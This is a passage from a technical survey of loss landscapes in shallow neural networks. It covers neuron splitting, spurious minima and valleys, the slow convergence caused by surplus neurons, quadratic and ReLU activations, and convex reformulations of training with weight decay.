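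They prove that such a neuron exists at every non-global minimum with m ≤ k whose neurons have total length at most k. No proof shows that all bad minima satisfy this length condition. For local minima in general, they prove only the much weaker bound km. To check the condition, they ran gradient descent 500 times for each k = m from 6 to 100, plus 100 runs from starts with a total length of about 2k². Every minimum they found satisfied it, with totals clustered just below k. At all of these minima, every neuron had an inner Hessian with a negative eigenvalue, so splitting any one of them would have turned the minimum into a saddle point.

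This explains how a particular bad minimum becomes a saddle point, but it does not show that the wider network has no bad minima. A split point has two neurons in the same direction, and such points form a thin subset of the wider network's weight space. The theorem does not cover minima whose k + 1 neurons all point in different directions. The bad minimum that Safran and Shamir certified for k = 8 and m = 9 is of this kind, since its two neurons on the broken direction do not coincide. Gradient descent that escapes an old minimum reaches a lower loss but may still end in a new bad minimum, and *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* reports families of bad minima that still trap runs at m = k + 1. Safran and colleagues acknowledge that new minima may form once m > k, but argue from the earlier experiments that they are less common.

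The argument can be repeated at larger widths wherever the inner Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, so a trap that first appears at one width may become a saddle at the next. But the negative eigenvalue is not guaranteed for other teachers. The planar trap of Zimmermann and colleagues remains a local minimum at every width, so the inner Hessian of the neuron they split cannot have a negative eigenvalue. If it did, the split point would be a saddle by the second-order test.

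### Counting saddles against solutions

Splitting also multiplies stationary points, since many different groups of neurons can act as the copies. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, count the resulting flat sets. They assume that k is the smallest width that reaches zero loss, that the solution at this width is unique up to reordering, and that the activation is smooth and not homogeneous, which excludes the ReLU. A stationary point with r < k neurons, all distinct and active, gives

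G(r, m) = Σᵢ (−1)^(r−i) C(r, i) iᵐ, with i running from 1 to r,

flat sets at width m. This is the number of ways to sort m neurons into r non-empty groups of copies. The solutions form T(k, m) flat pieces, a larger number than G(k, m), because surplus neurons in a solution can also be idle, or can cancel one another.

With k = 10 and m = 11, the solutions form 239,500,800 pieces. Each stationary point of a nine-neuron network, counting reorderings of its neurons as the same point, gives 419,126,400 sets of non-global stationary points. With one extra neuron, the ratio of these sets to solution pieces grows like k/4, so it gets worse for larger problems. In very wide networks, the solution pieces outnumber the non-global sets, provided the smaller networks do not have too many distinct stationary points. The total number of non-global sets is then at most ((k−1)/k)ᵐ times the number of solution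 pieces. For k = 10 and m = 100, that factor is less than 3 in 100,000.

One extra neuron also joins the k! separate solutions into a single connected set. An idle neuron can move until its input weights match those of an active neuron, and the active neuron's output weight can then shift to it. The original neuron is now idle and can move in the same way. Repeating this reorders the neurons without changing the loss.

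In experiments with a four-neuron teacher, students with five neurons reached a global minimum from only some of 50 random starts, whereas students with 45 neurons always did. The counts of global and non-global sets are consistent with this result but do not prove it, because they don't measure how large a region of starting points leads to each set, and some of the non-global sets may contain minima as well as saddles. Şimşek and colleagues prove that if the narrow point is a strict saddle, with a direction of negative curvature, all its descendants are strict saddles too.

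### The cost near the solution

The extra neurons that turn bad minima into saddle points also flatten the loss around the global minima. For a network with no extra neurons (m = k) and an orthonormal teacher, Safran and colleagues show that every eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix at every global minimum is at least ¼ − 1/(2π), about 0.09. The loss is therefore strongly convex nearby (it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction), and gradient descent that starts close enough converges exponentially fast.

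With a surplus neuron, the loss no longer grows quadratically in every direction from a global minimum. At a global minimum with m > k, every student neuron is zero or a positive multiple of a teacher neuron, and the multiples for each teacher neuron sum to 1. Suppose two student neurons both equal ½v, where v is a teacher neuron of length 1. Let them move to ½v + εu and ½v − εu, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to v. The output is then wrong only in the wedge between their folds. The error there is of order ε, and a fraction of order ε of the inputs falls in the wedge, so the loss is of order ε·ε² = ε³. For Gaussian inputs it is about 0.42ε³. If both neurons move by +εu instead, the loss is about ε². At ε = 0.1, the two losses are about 0.0004 and 0.01.

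The PL inequality fails for the same reason. The gradient at the splayed point has length of order ε², so its squared length is of order ε⁴, while the loss is of order ε³. The squared length divided by the loss tends to zero with ε, so no constant μ > 0 satisfies the inequality, however small the neighbourhood.

Local convexity also fails, even though the solutions here form straight segments rather than curves. Take a teacher with neurons v₁ and v₂ and a student with neurons ½v₁, ½v₁ and (1−η)v₂, where η > 0 is small. The third neuron is slightly too short, so the student's output is too small on half of the fold shared by the other two, and splaying those two apart lowers the loss. The loss therefore curves downwards at this point, however small η is. Safran and colleagues prove that such points exist in every neighbourhood of every global minimum at which all the student's neurons are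 non-zero, for any m > k and d > 1.

Most directions are still harmless. Consider a global minimum at which each teacher neuron has equally many equal copies, and displace every student neuron at right angles to itself. Let gᵢ be the summed displacement of the copies of teacher neuron i, and g the sum of all the gᵢ. The curvature along the displacement is then at least

¼ (‖g‖² + (1 − 2/π) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖²),

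up to an error of higher order. This is zero only if the displacements cancel within every group of copies, which a random direction almost never does. Safran and colleagues conjecture that the error term does no harm, and they support this with experiments. For functions with this kind of curvature, they prove that gradient descent with small random perturbations converges from a nearby start.

### Learning one neuron with several

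Training can be slow even when most directions behave well, because gradient descent quickly removes the errors along the good directions and is left with those along the bad ones. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, prove that this happens in the simplest case, with one teacher neuron, m ≥ 2 student neurons with output weights 1, Gaussian inputs and the population loss. Gradient descent from a small random start still reaches a global minimum with high probability, but the loss falls only like t⁻³, whereas it falls exponentially when m = 1. They also prove a matching lower bound for gradient flow, so the t⁻³ rate is tight even with one surplus neuron.

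Training goes through three phases. While the student neurons are still short, they all turn towards the teacher. They then grow, and the shortfall in their combined length along the teacher's direction shrinks exponentially. In the third phase, only the gaps between the neurons' sideways components remain, as in the splayed pair above. If the gap is ε, the loss is of order ε³ and its slope of order ε². Under gradient flow dε/dt is therefore about −cε² for some constant c, so ε shrinks like 1/t and the loss like 1/t³. Xu and Du prove that the total gap between the neurons is at least a constant divided by t. To cut the loss by a factor of 1,000, training must run about ten times as long, whereas exponential convergence would need only a fixed amount of extra time.

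The general argument replaces the PL inequality with a weaker one. Xu and Du show that near the solution ‖∇L‖ is at least a constant times L^(2/3). Since L falls at the rate ‖∇L‖² along the flow, dL/dt ≤ −cL^(4/3), so L decays at least as fast as t⁻³. An earlier bound by Zhou and colleagues (2021) has L in place of L^(2/3) and gives only a t⁻¹ rate. This earlier bound covers teachers with several neurons, but only from starting points where the loss is already small.

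The exponent depends on the activation. For a smooth activation, splaying two copies changes the output by order ε² everywhere, so the loss is of order ε⁴. The same calculation then gives ε of order t^(−1/2) and a loss of order t⁻². According to Xu and Du, Richert and colleagues observed this t⁻² rate in 2022 in experiments with the error function. The convergence rate also depends on the target. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Tinaz and colleagues that when a ReLU network learns a linear function, gradient descent from a moderately small random start converges at an exponential rate, despite saddles without negative curvature.

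The splitting theorems hold at any width and assume nothing about the data beyond the conditions on the inner Hessian. However, they cover only stationary points that come from a narrower network, and they do not identify which of these points training reaches. The results of Safran and colleagues, like the local analysis around the solutions, assume ReLU neurons with output weights fixed at 1, Gaussian inputs, the population loss and an orthonormal teacher. Xu and Du's theorem is the only one proved here that shows gradient descent converging from a random start to zero loss, and it requires a teacher with a single neuron, a small starting scale and a small step size.

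## How wide must a network be before its whole loss landscape is free of traps?

The splitting theorems cover only the points that a wider network inherits from a narrower one. To exclude bad minima altogether, a theorem has to cover every point of the landscape. Several theorems do this for the empirical loss with few or no conditions on the training data. However, they need either a special activation, about as many neurons as examples, or a weaker definition of a trap.

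### Quadratic neurons

The cleanest results concern the activation σ(z) = z². With output scale α = 1, the network computes

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢ·x)² = xᵀMx, with M = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ.

The symmetric d × d matrix M determines the function the network computes. The loss is a least-squares function of M and therefore convex, so a spurious minimum can exist only where small changes to the weights cannot move M in a direction that lowers the loss.

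*Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* (Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee, 2017) proves that the loss landscape has no traps if m ≥ 2d, only the input weights are trained, and at least d of the fixed output weights are positive and at least d negative. The theorem holds for any inputs, any labels and any number of examples.

The proof uses the matrix E = (1/n) Σⱼ eⱼxⱼxⱼᵀ, where eⱼ is again the error on example j. E is the gradient of the loss with respect to M, and the loss is convex in M, so any point with E = 0 is a global minimum. The gradient with respect to wᵢ is 2aᵢEwᵢ, so at a stationary point Ewᵢ = 0 for every neuron with a non-zero output weight. If these weight vectors span all d dimensions, E must be zero.

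Suppose they do not. There are at least d neurons with positive output weights, and since their weight vectors do not span the space, they are linearly dependent. We can therefore find numbers cᵢ, not all zero, with Σᵢ aᵢcᵢwᵢ = 0, where the sum runs over the positive neurons. If we move each of these neurons from wᵢ to wᵢ + cᵢv, for any vector v, the first-order change in M cancels by our choice of the cᵢ, and M gains only (Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ²)vvᵀ. To leading order the loss changes by (Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ²)vᵀEv. At a local minimum this cannot be negative, so vᵀEv ≥ 0 for every v. Moving the negative neurons in the same way gives vᵀEv ≤ 0, and hence E = 0.

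By the same argument, every saddle point has a direction of negative curvature, because one of these moves lowers the loss whenever E ≠ 0. Gradient descent from a random start therefore ends at a global minimum, though the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

A global minimum need not fit the data. A quadratic form has only d(d + 1)/2 free coefficients, so it cannot match arbitrary labels on more examples than that. With fewer examples, the matrices xⱼxⱼᵀ are linearly independent for almost all inputs, so E = 0 implies that every error is zero.

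Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, halve the required width to m ≥ d. They fix all output weights at 1, allow any smooth convex loss and add weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Because the output weights are all 1, M cannot have negative eigenvalues and the network cannot fit a negative label, but minimising over such matrices is still a convex problem.

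They also prove a result for networks with m < d, provided that m(m + 1)/2 > n. For 10,000 examples, 141 neurons are enough if the input has more than 141 coordinates. The proof adds a further term Σᵢ wᵢᵀCwᵢ to the loss, where C is a small random matrix without negative eigenvalues. A stationary point with m linearly independent weight vectors can exist only if C lies in a set of dimension d(d + 1)/2 − m(m + 1)/2 + n. This is less than the d(d + 1)/2 dimensions available, so a random C lies in that set with probability zero. With probability one, the weight vectors are therefore dependent at every stationary point, and moves like the one above show that every local minimum is global. The minimum of the altered loss is close to that of the original, but the theorem does not exclude spurious minima of the original loss. The abstract omits this limitation, and so do Venturi and colleagues when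 they cite the result.

If training also changes the output weights, spurious minima can exist at any width. Suppose all labels are positive, every wᵢ is zero and every aᵢ is negative. Small changes leave the aᵢ negative, so the output stays at or below zero and the loss cannot fall. Venturi and colleagues prove that the landscape nevertheless has no spurious valleys when m ≥ 2d + 1. They also prove that for every m ≤ d − 1, some data distribution creates spurious valleys.

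Networks need far fewer neurons when the data are less adversarial. In experiments by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues with d = 20, n = 100 and labels from a quadratic teacher, all random starts reached a global minimum about half the time at m ≈ 5.5, far below 2d = 40. Near that width, the number of input weights, md, passes the number of examples. In *On the Impact of Overparameterization on the Training of a Shallow Neural Network*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023) prove that gradient flow from a random start recovers the teacher's matrix M whenever m ≥ k. Their result is for the population loss with Gaussian inputs and a quadratic teacher with k ≤ d neurons. The ReLU student has traps at m = k partly because a neuron pointing the wrong way computes the wrong function, whereas a quadratic neuron gives the same output for w and −w.

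### Counting dimensions for other activations

For a general activation there is no matrix M, but Venturi and colleagues prove that a network has no spurious valleys if its width m is at least the dimension of the linear space spanned by all the functions x ↦ σ(w·x) that a neuron can compute. This dimension is at most of order dᵖ for a polynomial activation of degree p, and infinite for any other continuous activation over a continuous input distribution. On a training set, only the values at the n training inputs matter, so the dimension is at most n. The empirical loss therefore has no spurious valleys if m ≥ n, whatever the activation and the data.

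We can construct the path explicitly. We write each neuron's outputs on the n examples as a vector. If these m vectors span everything that neurons can produce, some choice of output weights achieves the best possible loss. The loss is convex in the output weights, so it never rises along a straight line to that choice. If the vectors do not span the space, at least one is a linear combination of the others, since there are enough neurons to span it. We can shift this neuron's output weight onto the others in the right proportions without changing the function. Its input weights then have no effect on the function, so we can move them until the neuron produces a vector outside the span of the others. We repeat this until the vectors span the space, then follow the straight line. The loss never rises along the whole path.

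This works without any knowledge of the geometry of the problem. Venturi and colleagues regard that as a warning, since the proof implies nothing about the population loss, where the dimension is usually infinite. For that loss, they prove instead that with ReLU, softplus, sigmoid and other non-negative activations, for d ≥ 2 and any width m, some data distribution creates a valley whose floor lies arbitrarily far above the global minimum. The two results are compatible because such a distribution must have more than m distinct inputs. The valley also has positive volume, so a random start may land in it.

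These distributions are worst cases. For activations like the ReLU, general data and a sufficiently regular target, Venturi and colleagues show that, with high probability, there is a path from a random start to within roughly 1/m of the lowest loss any predictor could reach, and the loss never increases along it. Only the output weights change along this path.

Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, study a related kind of trap, the basin, which is a closed, bounded set of points such that every point just outside it has a higher loss than the points next to it inside. They prove that every basin contains a global minimum if m ≥ n, the loss is convex in the outputs, the activation is continuous and some coordinate has a different value for every input. For shallow networks this already follows from the absence of spurious valleys, but their theorem also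 covers deep networks whose last hidden layer has at least n neurons.

They also show that the threshold cannot be lowered in general. For any n distinct scalar inputs, they construct labels and a network with n − 1 neurons whose loss has a strict spurious minimum. The labels and the network are specially chosen, so the result does not mean that a typical network with n − 1 neurons has such a trap.

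### A flat minimum with a way out

For many activations, Li and colleagues prove the stronger result that an arbitrarily small change to the weights leads from any point to one where a strictly decreasing path to a global minimum begins. According to Sun and colleagues, an older theorem claimed that sigmoid networks with m ≥ n have no spurious local minima, and its proof relied on this property. The property does not imply that, and the theorem is false. Ding, Li and Sun disproved it by showing that, for any three or more distinct scalar inputs, some choice of labels gives a sigmoid network a spurious local minimum, however wide it is. They extended this to a large class of smooth activations and to generic inputs in d dimensions, as long as n exceeds a number of order d².

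Neuron splitting may explain that number. A network with a single neuron has a strict local minimum if its errors satisfy Σⱼ eⱼσ(w·xⱼ) = 0 and Σⱼ eⱼσ′(w·xⱼ)xⱼ = 0 and its inner Hessian is positive definite. If we fix the inner Hessian in advance, these conditions become 1 + d + d(d + 1)/2 linear equations in the n errors. With enough examples, we can solve them and choose labels that produce those errors. For d = 1 there are three equations, matching the three inputs in the sigmoid theorem. Splitting the neuron into m copies with positive shares then gives a local minimum at width m.

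The exponential activation σ(z) = eᶻ makes such a minimum easy to see. Take the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels 0, 3 and 0, and a network with three neurons. Set all input weights to 0 and all output weights to ⅓, so that the output is 1 everywhere and the loss is 1. As long as the output weights stay positive, the network is a sum of upward-curving functions, and no such function can follow a bump. The best fit by a convex function is in fact the constant 1, so no small change lowers the loss. But three neurons can fit three examples exactly, and the following route gets there without the loss ever rising:

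| Point on the route | Output weights | Input weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious minimum | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| After sliding along the flat part | 2, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| After tilting two neurons | 2, −1, 0 | 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.84 |
| Global minimum | 26.5, −11.8, −11.8 | 0.5, 1, 0 | 0 |

In the second row the network still outputs 1, but it now has a neuron with a negative output weight and can bend downwards. The spurious minima form a flat triangle within a larger plane of equal loss, and the rest of the plane consists of saddle points. The triangle isn't a basin, because the network can leave it along the plane without the loss rising.

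Gradient descent does not always find a way out, even when one exists. Near the middle of the triangle, the loss curves upwards in every direction that leaves the plane, so gradient flow that starts close by settles at another point of the triangle, where the loss is 1. Gradient flow therefore fails from an open set of starting points, even though m = n and there are no spurious valleys. Random noise in the updates could carry the weights along the triangle to its edge, as it seems to have done in Fukumizu and Amari's experiment.

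### ReLU networks, region by region

A ReLU network always has flat spurious minima of a cruder kind, in which every neuron is off for every example. To determine how common spurious minima are, several papers divide the weight space into regions by on/off pattern, an m × n table of zeros and ones that records which neurons are on for which examples. Within each region the pattern is fixed, so the output is linear in the products aᵢwᵢ and the loss is convex in them. Liu (2020), in *Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks Part 1*, concludes that every local minimum inside a region has the lowest loss in that region.

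The lowest loss in one region may still be higher than the lowest loss in another. Liu's example has one neuron with output weight 1, and inputs (1,0) and (0,1), both with label 1. If the neuron is on for both examples, the best weight vector is (1,1), with loss 0. If it is on for only one, the best loss is ¼, and if it is off for both, the loss is always ½.

Whether a region contains bad minima depends on how many independent ways its weights can change the outputs. Let gⱼ be the gradient of f(xⱼ) with respect to all md input weights. At a stationary point inside a region, Σⱼ eⱼgⱼ = 0. If the n vectors gⱼ are linearly independent, which requires md ≥ n, every error must be zero. Soudry and Carmon (2016) proved a theorem of this kind. As summarised in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023), it shows that if md ≥ n,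 then for almost every data set every differentiable local minimum has zero loss. The theorem concerns the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope where the ReLU is flat, and assumes a particular kind of dropout noise. It does not cover minima on the boundaries between regions, where the loss has a kink.

Karhadkar and colleagues need no noise and treat the ordinary ReLU, but their result covers only most regions. Suppose md ≥ n and m is at least a constant times log(n/(εd)). Then for generic data, in all but a fraction ε of the patterns, every differentiable stationary point with non-zero output weights is a global minimum. The proof uses the fact that a random square matrix of zeros and ones is almost always invertible, which makes the vectors gⱼ linearly independent for most patterns.

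The word "most" here refers to all 2^(mn) tables, including those that no choice of weights can produce. If the inputs are in general position, the number of patterns that do occur is

(2 Σᵢ C(n − 1, i))ᵐ, with i running from 0 to d − 1.

With input dimension d = 2 and n = 10 training examples, a neuron can produce 20 of the 1,024 conceivable on/off patterns. Five neurons, enough for md = n, can together produce 3.2 million of about 10¹⁵ patterns, or about three in a billion. A theorem that holds for all but one in a million patterns could therefore cover none of those the network can produce.

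The gap disappears when d ≥ n, because then every pattern occurs. In that case a linear function can already fit any labels on generic inputs, so the problem is not hard. For scalar inputs with biases, Karhadkar and colleagues count only the regions that exist and also account for minima on the boundaries. They show that all but a fraction ε of these regions have no bad local minima if m is at least of order n log(n/ε), a width at which there are already no spurious valleys.

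Counting regions also gives a tiny region the same weight as a huge one, although a random starting point is more likely to land in the huge one. The paper therefore bounds the total volume of the bad regions too, under additional assumptions, mainly that the inputs are sufficiently spread out. Even then, the result only describes where the bad minima lie. Gradient descent may cross many regions before it stops, so it could start in a good region and end in a bad one.

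### Landscapes known completely

We know every stationary point for very simple targets. Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (*Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks*, 2021) train networks with one input, biases and an output bias to match a straight line αx + β (here α is the slope, not the output scale) on an interval of length T. They minimise the population loss, which is the integral of the squared error over the interval.

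With ReLU neurons, the only spurious minima are those where every neuron is dead, outputting zero throughout the interval, apart from some where neurons would switch on exactly at an endpoint and their weights have the right signs. The network then outputs a constant, the target's value at the midpoint, and its loss is α²T³/12. These minima exist at every width and form a single connected set.

There are also saddle points where the network computes a zigzag around the target, with an even number q of equally spaced kinks. Each of the q + 1 pieces misses the target's slope by α/(q + 1), and adding up the errors gives a loss of

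α²T³ / (12(q + 1)⁴).

For α = T = 1, the loss is about 0.083 with dead neurons, 0.001 at a saddle with two kinks and 0.0001 at a saddle with four. The number of kinks, q, can be any even number up to m, so a wide network has many such loss levels, and training could look finished at the lower ones. With leaky ReLU or quadratic neurons, no spurious minima remain. Cheridito and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the leaky ReLU, but the result does not extend to all targets. Earlier work that Venturi and colleagues cite found bad minima in leaky ReLU networks on other data.

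Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova (2026), in *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks*, do the same analysis for the cubic activation σ(z) = z³. They first show that for σ(z) = zᵖ the loss can always be brought arbitrarily close to zero, but can equal zero only if the width m is at least p. In narrower networks the weights grow without bound as the loss approaches zero. For example, a single cubic neuron can compute ((1 + hx)³ − 1)/(3h) = x + hx² + h²x³/3. As h shrinks, this tends to x, but the output weight 1/(3h) tends to infinity. Three cubic neurons can compute x exactly, since (x + 1)³ + (x − 1)³ − 2x³ = 6x.

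Unlike quadratic neurons, cubic neurons create spurious minima, and these contain no dead neurons. All neurons cross zero at the midpoint of the interval, so together they act as one cubic neuron. It is the best one with that crossing point, and its loss is α²T³/75. Such a point is a minimum only if exactly one neuron slopes in the same direction as the target and all the others slope the opposite way. The splitting theorems give the same sign pattern for a neuron with a negative definite inner Hessian, and it can occur at any width. If two or more neurons slope in the target's direction, the point is a saddle.

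The quadratic theorems for the empirical loss hold for arbitrary data, but they assume fixed output weights and m ≥ d or 2d, or else a slightly altered loss. The theorems on valleys and basins cover every continuous activation and essentially any data once m ≥ n, but allow flat spurious minima. The ReLU results need only about n weights, but do not cover minima on kinks or, without dropout noise, some of the regions. The complete classifications hold at every width, but only when the target is a straight line in one dimension. All of these results describe the landscape, and only the quadratic ones that rule out both spurious minima and flat saddles also imply that gradient descent from a random start succeeds. They give no practical bound on the number of steps.

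## Can training a shallow network be rewritten as a convex problem?

The loss of a ReLU network is convex in the products aᵢwᵢ as long as the on/off pattern stays fixed, so the hard part of training is finding the right pattern. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) avoids this search by giving every possible pattern its own weight vectors in one larger convex problem. This problem has the same minimum value as the original if the network is wide enough and training includes weight decay.

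The original problem is to minimise

½ Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² + (β/2) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² + aᵢ²),

with output scale α = 1. The second term is weight decay, here on both layers, and β > 0 sets its strength. Pilanci and Ergen sum the squared errors instead of averaging them, which only rescales β.

### From neurons to patterns

Multiplying a neuron's input weights wᵢ by a positive constant and dividing its output weight aᵢ by the same constant leaves the function unchanged but alters the weight-decay penalty. The neuron's penalty is smallest when ‖wᵢ‖ = |aᵢ|, where it equals β|aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖. At a minimum of the training objective, the penalty on each neuron is therefore proportional to its mass, |aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖, and not to the square of its mass. Penalties of this kind favour sparse solutions, because the penalty per unit of mass is the same for small and large neurons, and a neuron that does not reduce the error enough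 shrinks to exactly zero.

On a fixed dataset, a neuron with weights w affects the error only through its outputs on the n examples. Let X be the n × d matrix whose rows are the inputs, and let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each example that switches the neuron on and a 0 for the others. The neuron's outputs are then DXw, which is linear in w as long as the pattern D stays the same. Only finitely many patterns D₁, …, D_P can occur.

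A neuron with a positive output weight adds DXv to the network's outputs, where v = aw, and costs β‖v‖. A neuron with a negative output weight subtracts DXu, where u = |a|w, and costs β‖u‖. If two neurons have the same pattern and the same sign, we can replace them by a single neuron with the sum of their vectors. The sum has the same pattern and gives the same total output, and it is no longer than the two vectors together. One v and one u per pattern are therefore enough, and the problem becomes to minimise

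½ ‖Σᵢ DᵢX(vᵢ − uᵢ) − y‖² + β Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖uᵢ‖), with i running from 1 to P,

subject to (2Dᵢ − I)Xvᵢ ≥ 0 and (2Dᵢ − I)Xuᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The constraints require vᵢ·xⱼ to be at least 0 where the vector's pattern is on and at most 0 where it is off. Without them, DᵢXvᵢ might not be the output of any ReLU neuron. The objective and the constraints are both convex. The penalty is a group lasso, which tends to set whole vectors to zero, leaving some patterns unused.

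To turn a solution back into a network, we create one neuron for each non-zero vector. A vector vᵢ becomes a neuron with input weights vᵢ/√‖vᵢ‖ and output weight √‖vᵢ‖, and a vector uᵢ becomes a neuron with input weights uᵢ/√‖uᵢ‖ and output weight −√‖uᵢ‖.

The two problems have the same minimum if m ≥ m*, where m* is the number of non-zero vectors in the sparsest optimal solution of the convex problem. m* is at most n. If an optimal solution had more than n non-zero vectors, their outputs on the n examples would be linearly dependent, so we could lengthen some vectors and shorten others without changing the network's outputs. The penalty changes linearly as we do this, so it must stay constant because the solution is optimal. We can continue until one vector reaches zero, and repeat until at most n remain. If m < m*, the network has too few neurons to represent any optimal solution of the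 convex problem, and limiting the number of non-zero vectors would make that problem non-convex.

Pilanci and Ergen prove the equivalence through convex duality. In *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020) map networks to the convex problem directly, much as above. They prove the stronger result that, for m ≥ m*, every optimal network can be obtained from a solution of the convex program by splitting and reordering neurons. Weight decay requires each copy in a split to scale the weights in both layers by the same factor.

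### Two points on a line

Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality*, use an example small enough to solve by hand. The inputs are −√3 and √3, both labels are 1, and β = 0.1. Appending a 1 for the bias turns the inputs into (−√3, 1) and (√3, 1). There are four patterns:

| Neuron is on at | Diagonal of D | Best vector of length 1 (slope, bias) | Its outputs at the two points |
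|---|---|---|---|
| neither point | 0, 0 | any | 0, 0 |
| −√3 only | 1, 0 | (−√3/2, ½) | 2, 0 |
| √3 only | 0, 1 | (√3/2, ½) | 0, 2 |
| both points | 1, 1 | (0, 1) | 1, 1 |

In every pattern, a vector of length 1 adds at most 2 to the sum of the two outputs, so the penalty for outputs p and q is at least β(p + q)/2. Minimising the sum of this penalty and the squared error gives p = q = 1 − β/2 = 0.95, slightly below the labels, and a minimum of β − β²/4 = 0.0975.

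Many networks reach this minimum. We can give the two one-sided vectors a length s each and the vector for both points a length 0.95 − 2s, for any s between 0 and 0.475. With s = 0, the network has one neuron and outputs 0.95 everywhere, so m* = 1. With s = 0.475, it has two neurons and outputs 0.475 near x = 0, rising to 0.95 at the two data points and continuing to rise beyond them. All these functions have the same objective value but differ away from the data.

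### The number of patterns

Let r be the rank of X, the number of dimensions the inputs span. The previous section's count of patterns for a single neuron, with r in place of d, is an upper bound on P and is at most 2r (e(n − 1)/r)ʳ. The convex program has 2dP variables and 2nP linear constraints, and Pilanci and Ergen bound the running time of a standard solver by a constant times d³r³(n/r)³ʳ. This is polynomial in n for fixed r, but exponential in r. With 1,000 examples there can be 2,000 patterns for r = 2, about a million for r = 3 and about 5 × 10²¹ for r = 10. The width m does not appear in the exponent, whereas the earlier brute-force method, which searched over the patterns of all m neurons jointly, took time of order 2ᵐnᵈᵐ.

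No algorithm is likely to avoid the exponential growth in general. Wang and Pilanci's *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training* (2023) proves that for classification with weight decay it is NP-hard even to come within about 0.6% of the optimum. The proof concerns the test of whether one more neuron could improve the network, which requires choosing the examples that neuron should be active on. In the worst case, this choice is as hard as Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. But if inputs from the same class never have a negative inner product and inputs from different classes never have a positive one, two neurons are enough and a small convex program finds them.

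Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, prove that training a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard even for two-dimensional inputs. This is compatible with the polynomial running time for fixed r because their problem has no weight decay and fixes a number of neurons that may be too small for the convex program to apply. Over-parameterisation, here meaning m ≥ m*, makes the low-dimensional problem tractable. Other hardness results concern different architectures. According to *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026), Goel and colleagues showed in 2021 that ReLU training is NP-hard even without hidden neurons. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest network with two hidden layers that computes a given function is NP-hard even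 for one-dimensional inputs.

### Sampling the patterns

Pilanci and Ergen suggest reducing the computation by drawing random weight vectors, recording their patterns and solving the convex program with only those patterns. The solution is still a valid network, but it may be worse than the optimum if the sample misses a pattern needed for the optimum. In the two-point example, a sample containing only the pattern "on at −√3" gives an objective of 0.549 instead of 0.0975, because the network outputs 0 at the other point.

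Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, study the convex program with sampled activation patterns for Gaussian inputs, when n/d is constant and d is large. They show that, with high probability, its minimum is at most C√(log 2n) times the true minimum, where C is a constant. This requires only on the order of max(m*, log n) patterns, but the constants are large. For n = 300 and d = 10, the theorem requires a width of more than 70,000, while about 30 neurons were enough to optimise the objective well in their experiment.

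### How the set of solutions changes with width

For the squared loss, the solutions of the convex program form a polytope (a convex region with flat sides). Kim and colleagues show that each vector has the same direction in every solution and only its length varies, as in the two-point example. A network of width m can represent only the solutions with at most m non-zero vectors, so the set of optimal networks changes in steps as m grows. Kim and colleagues call this a staircase of connectivity.

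At width m*, there are finitely many optimal networks, so each one is isolated. With one more neuron, some optimal networks form continuous families. A second critical width, M*, is the largest width at which an isolated optimum exists. Above M*, a path of optimal networks connects every solution to the versions of it with reordered neurons. Once the width m reaches the smaller of n + 1 and m* + M*, all optimal networks form one connected set.

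In the two-point example, m* = 1 and M* = 2. At width 1, the constant function is the only solution. At width 2, the copies of its neuron form a curve, but the network with two one-sided neurons remains isolated, whichever order its neurons are in. At width 3, the network can hold all three vectors, so s can move continuously from 0 to 0.475, which connects all the solutions.

Weight decay considerably shrinks the set of optimal weights. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (Eshima and Yamada, 2026) calculates the exact dimension of this set for one-dimensional inputs without bias. When the width m is large, the dimension is 2m − 2 without weight decay and m − 2 with it. The paper also shows that too much decay leaves only the zero network as a solution. If the output scale is 1/m and the decay coefficient β shrinks more slowly than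 1/m, the penalty for producing any fixed output eventually exceeds the resulting reduction in training loss.

### Spurious valleys and flat traps

The convex program also gives a simple proof that wide networks have no spurious valleys. Starting from any network, we first balance each neuron's weights across the two layers, which never raises the objective. We can then reduce the number of active neurons to at most n + 1 without changing the objective, by the same lengthening and shortening as before. The bound is n + 1 rather than n because the network may not be optimal, so we must also hold the penalty fixed. If m ≥ n + 1 + m*, there are enough idle neurons to hold an optimal network. Fading out the current neurons while fading in the optimal ones follows a straight line in the convex problem, so the objective never rises on the way to the minimum. Wang and colleagues prove this result,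 and Kim and colleagues lower the threshold to n + 1. Without weight decay, n neurons are enough.

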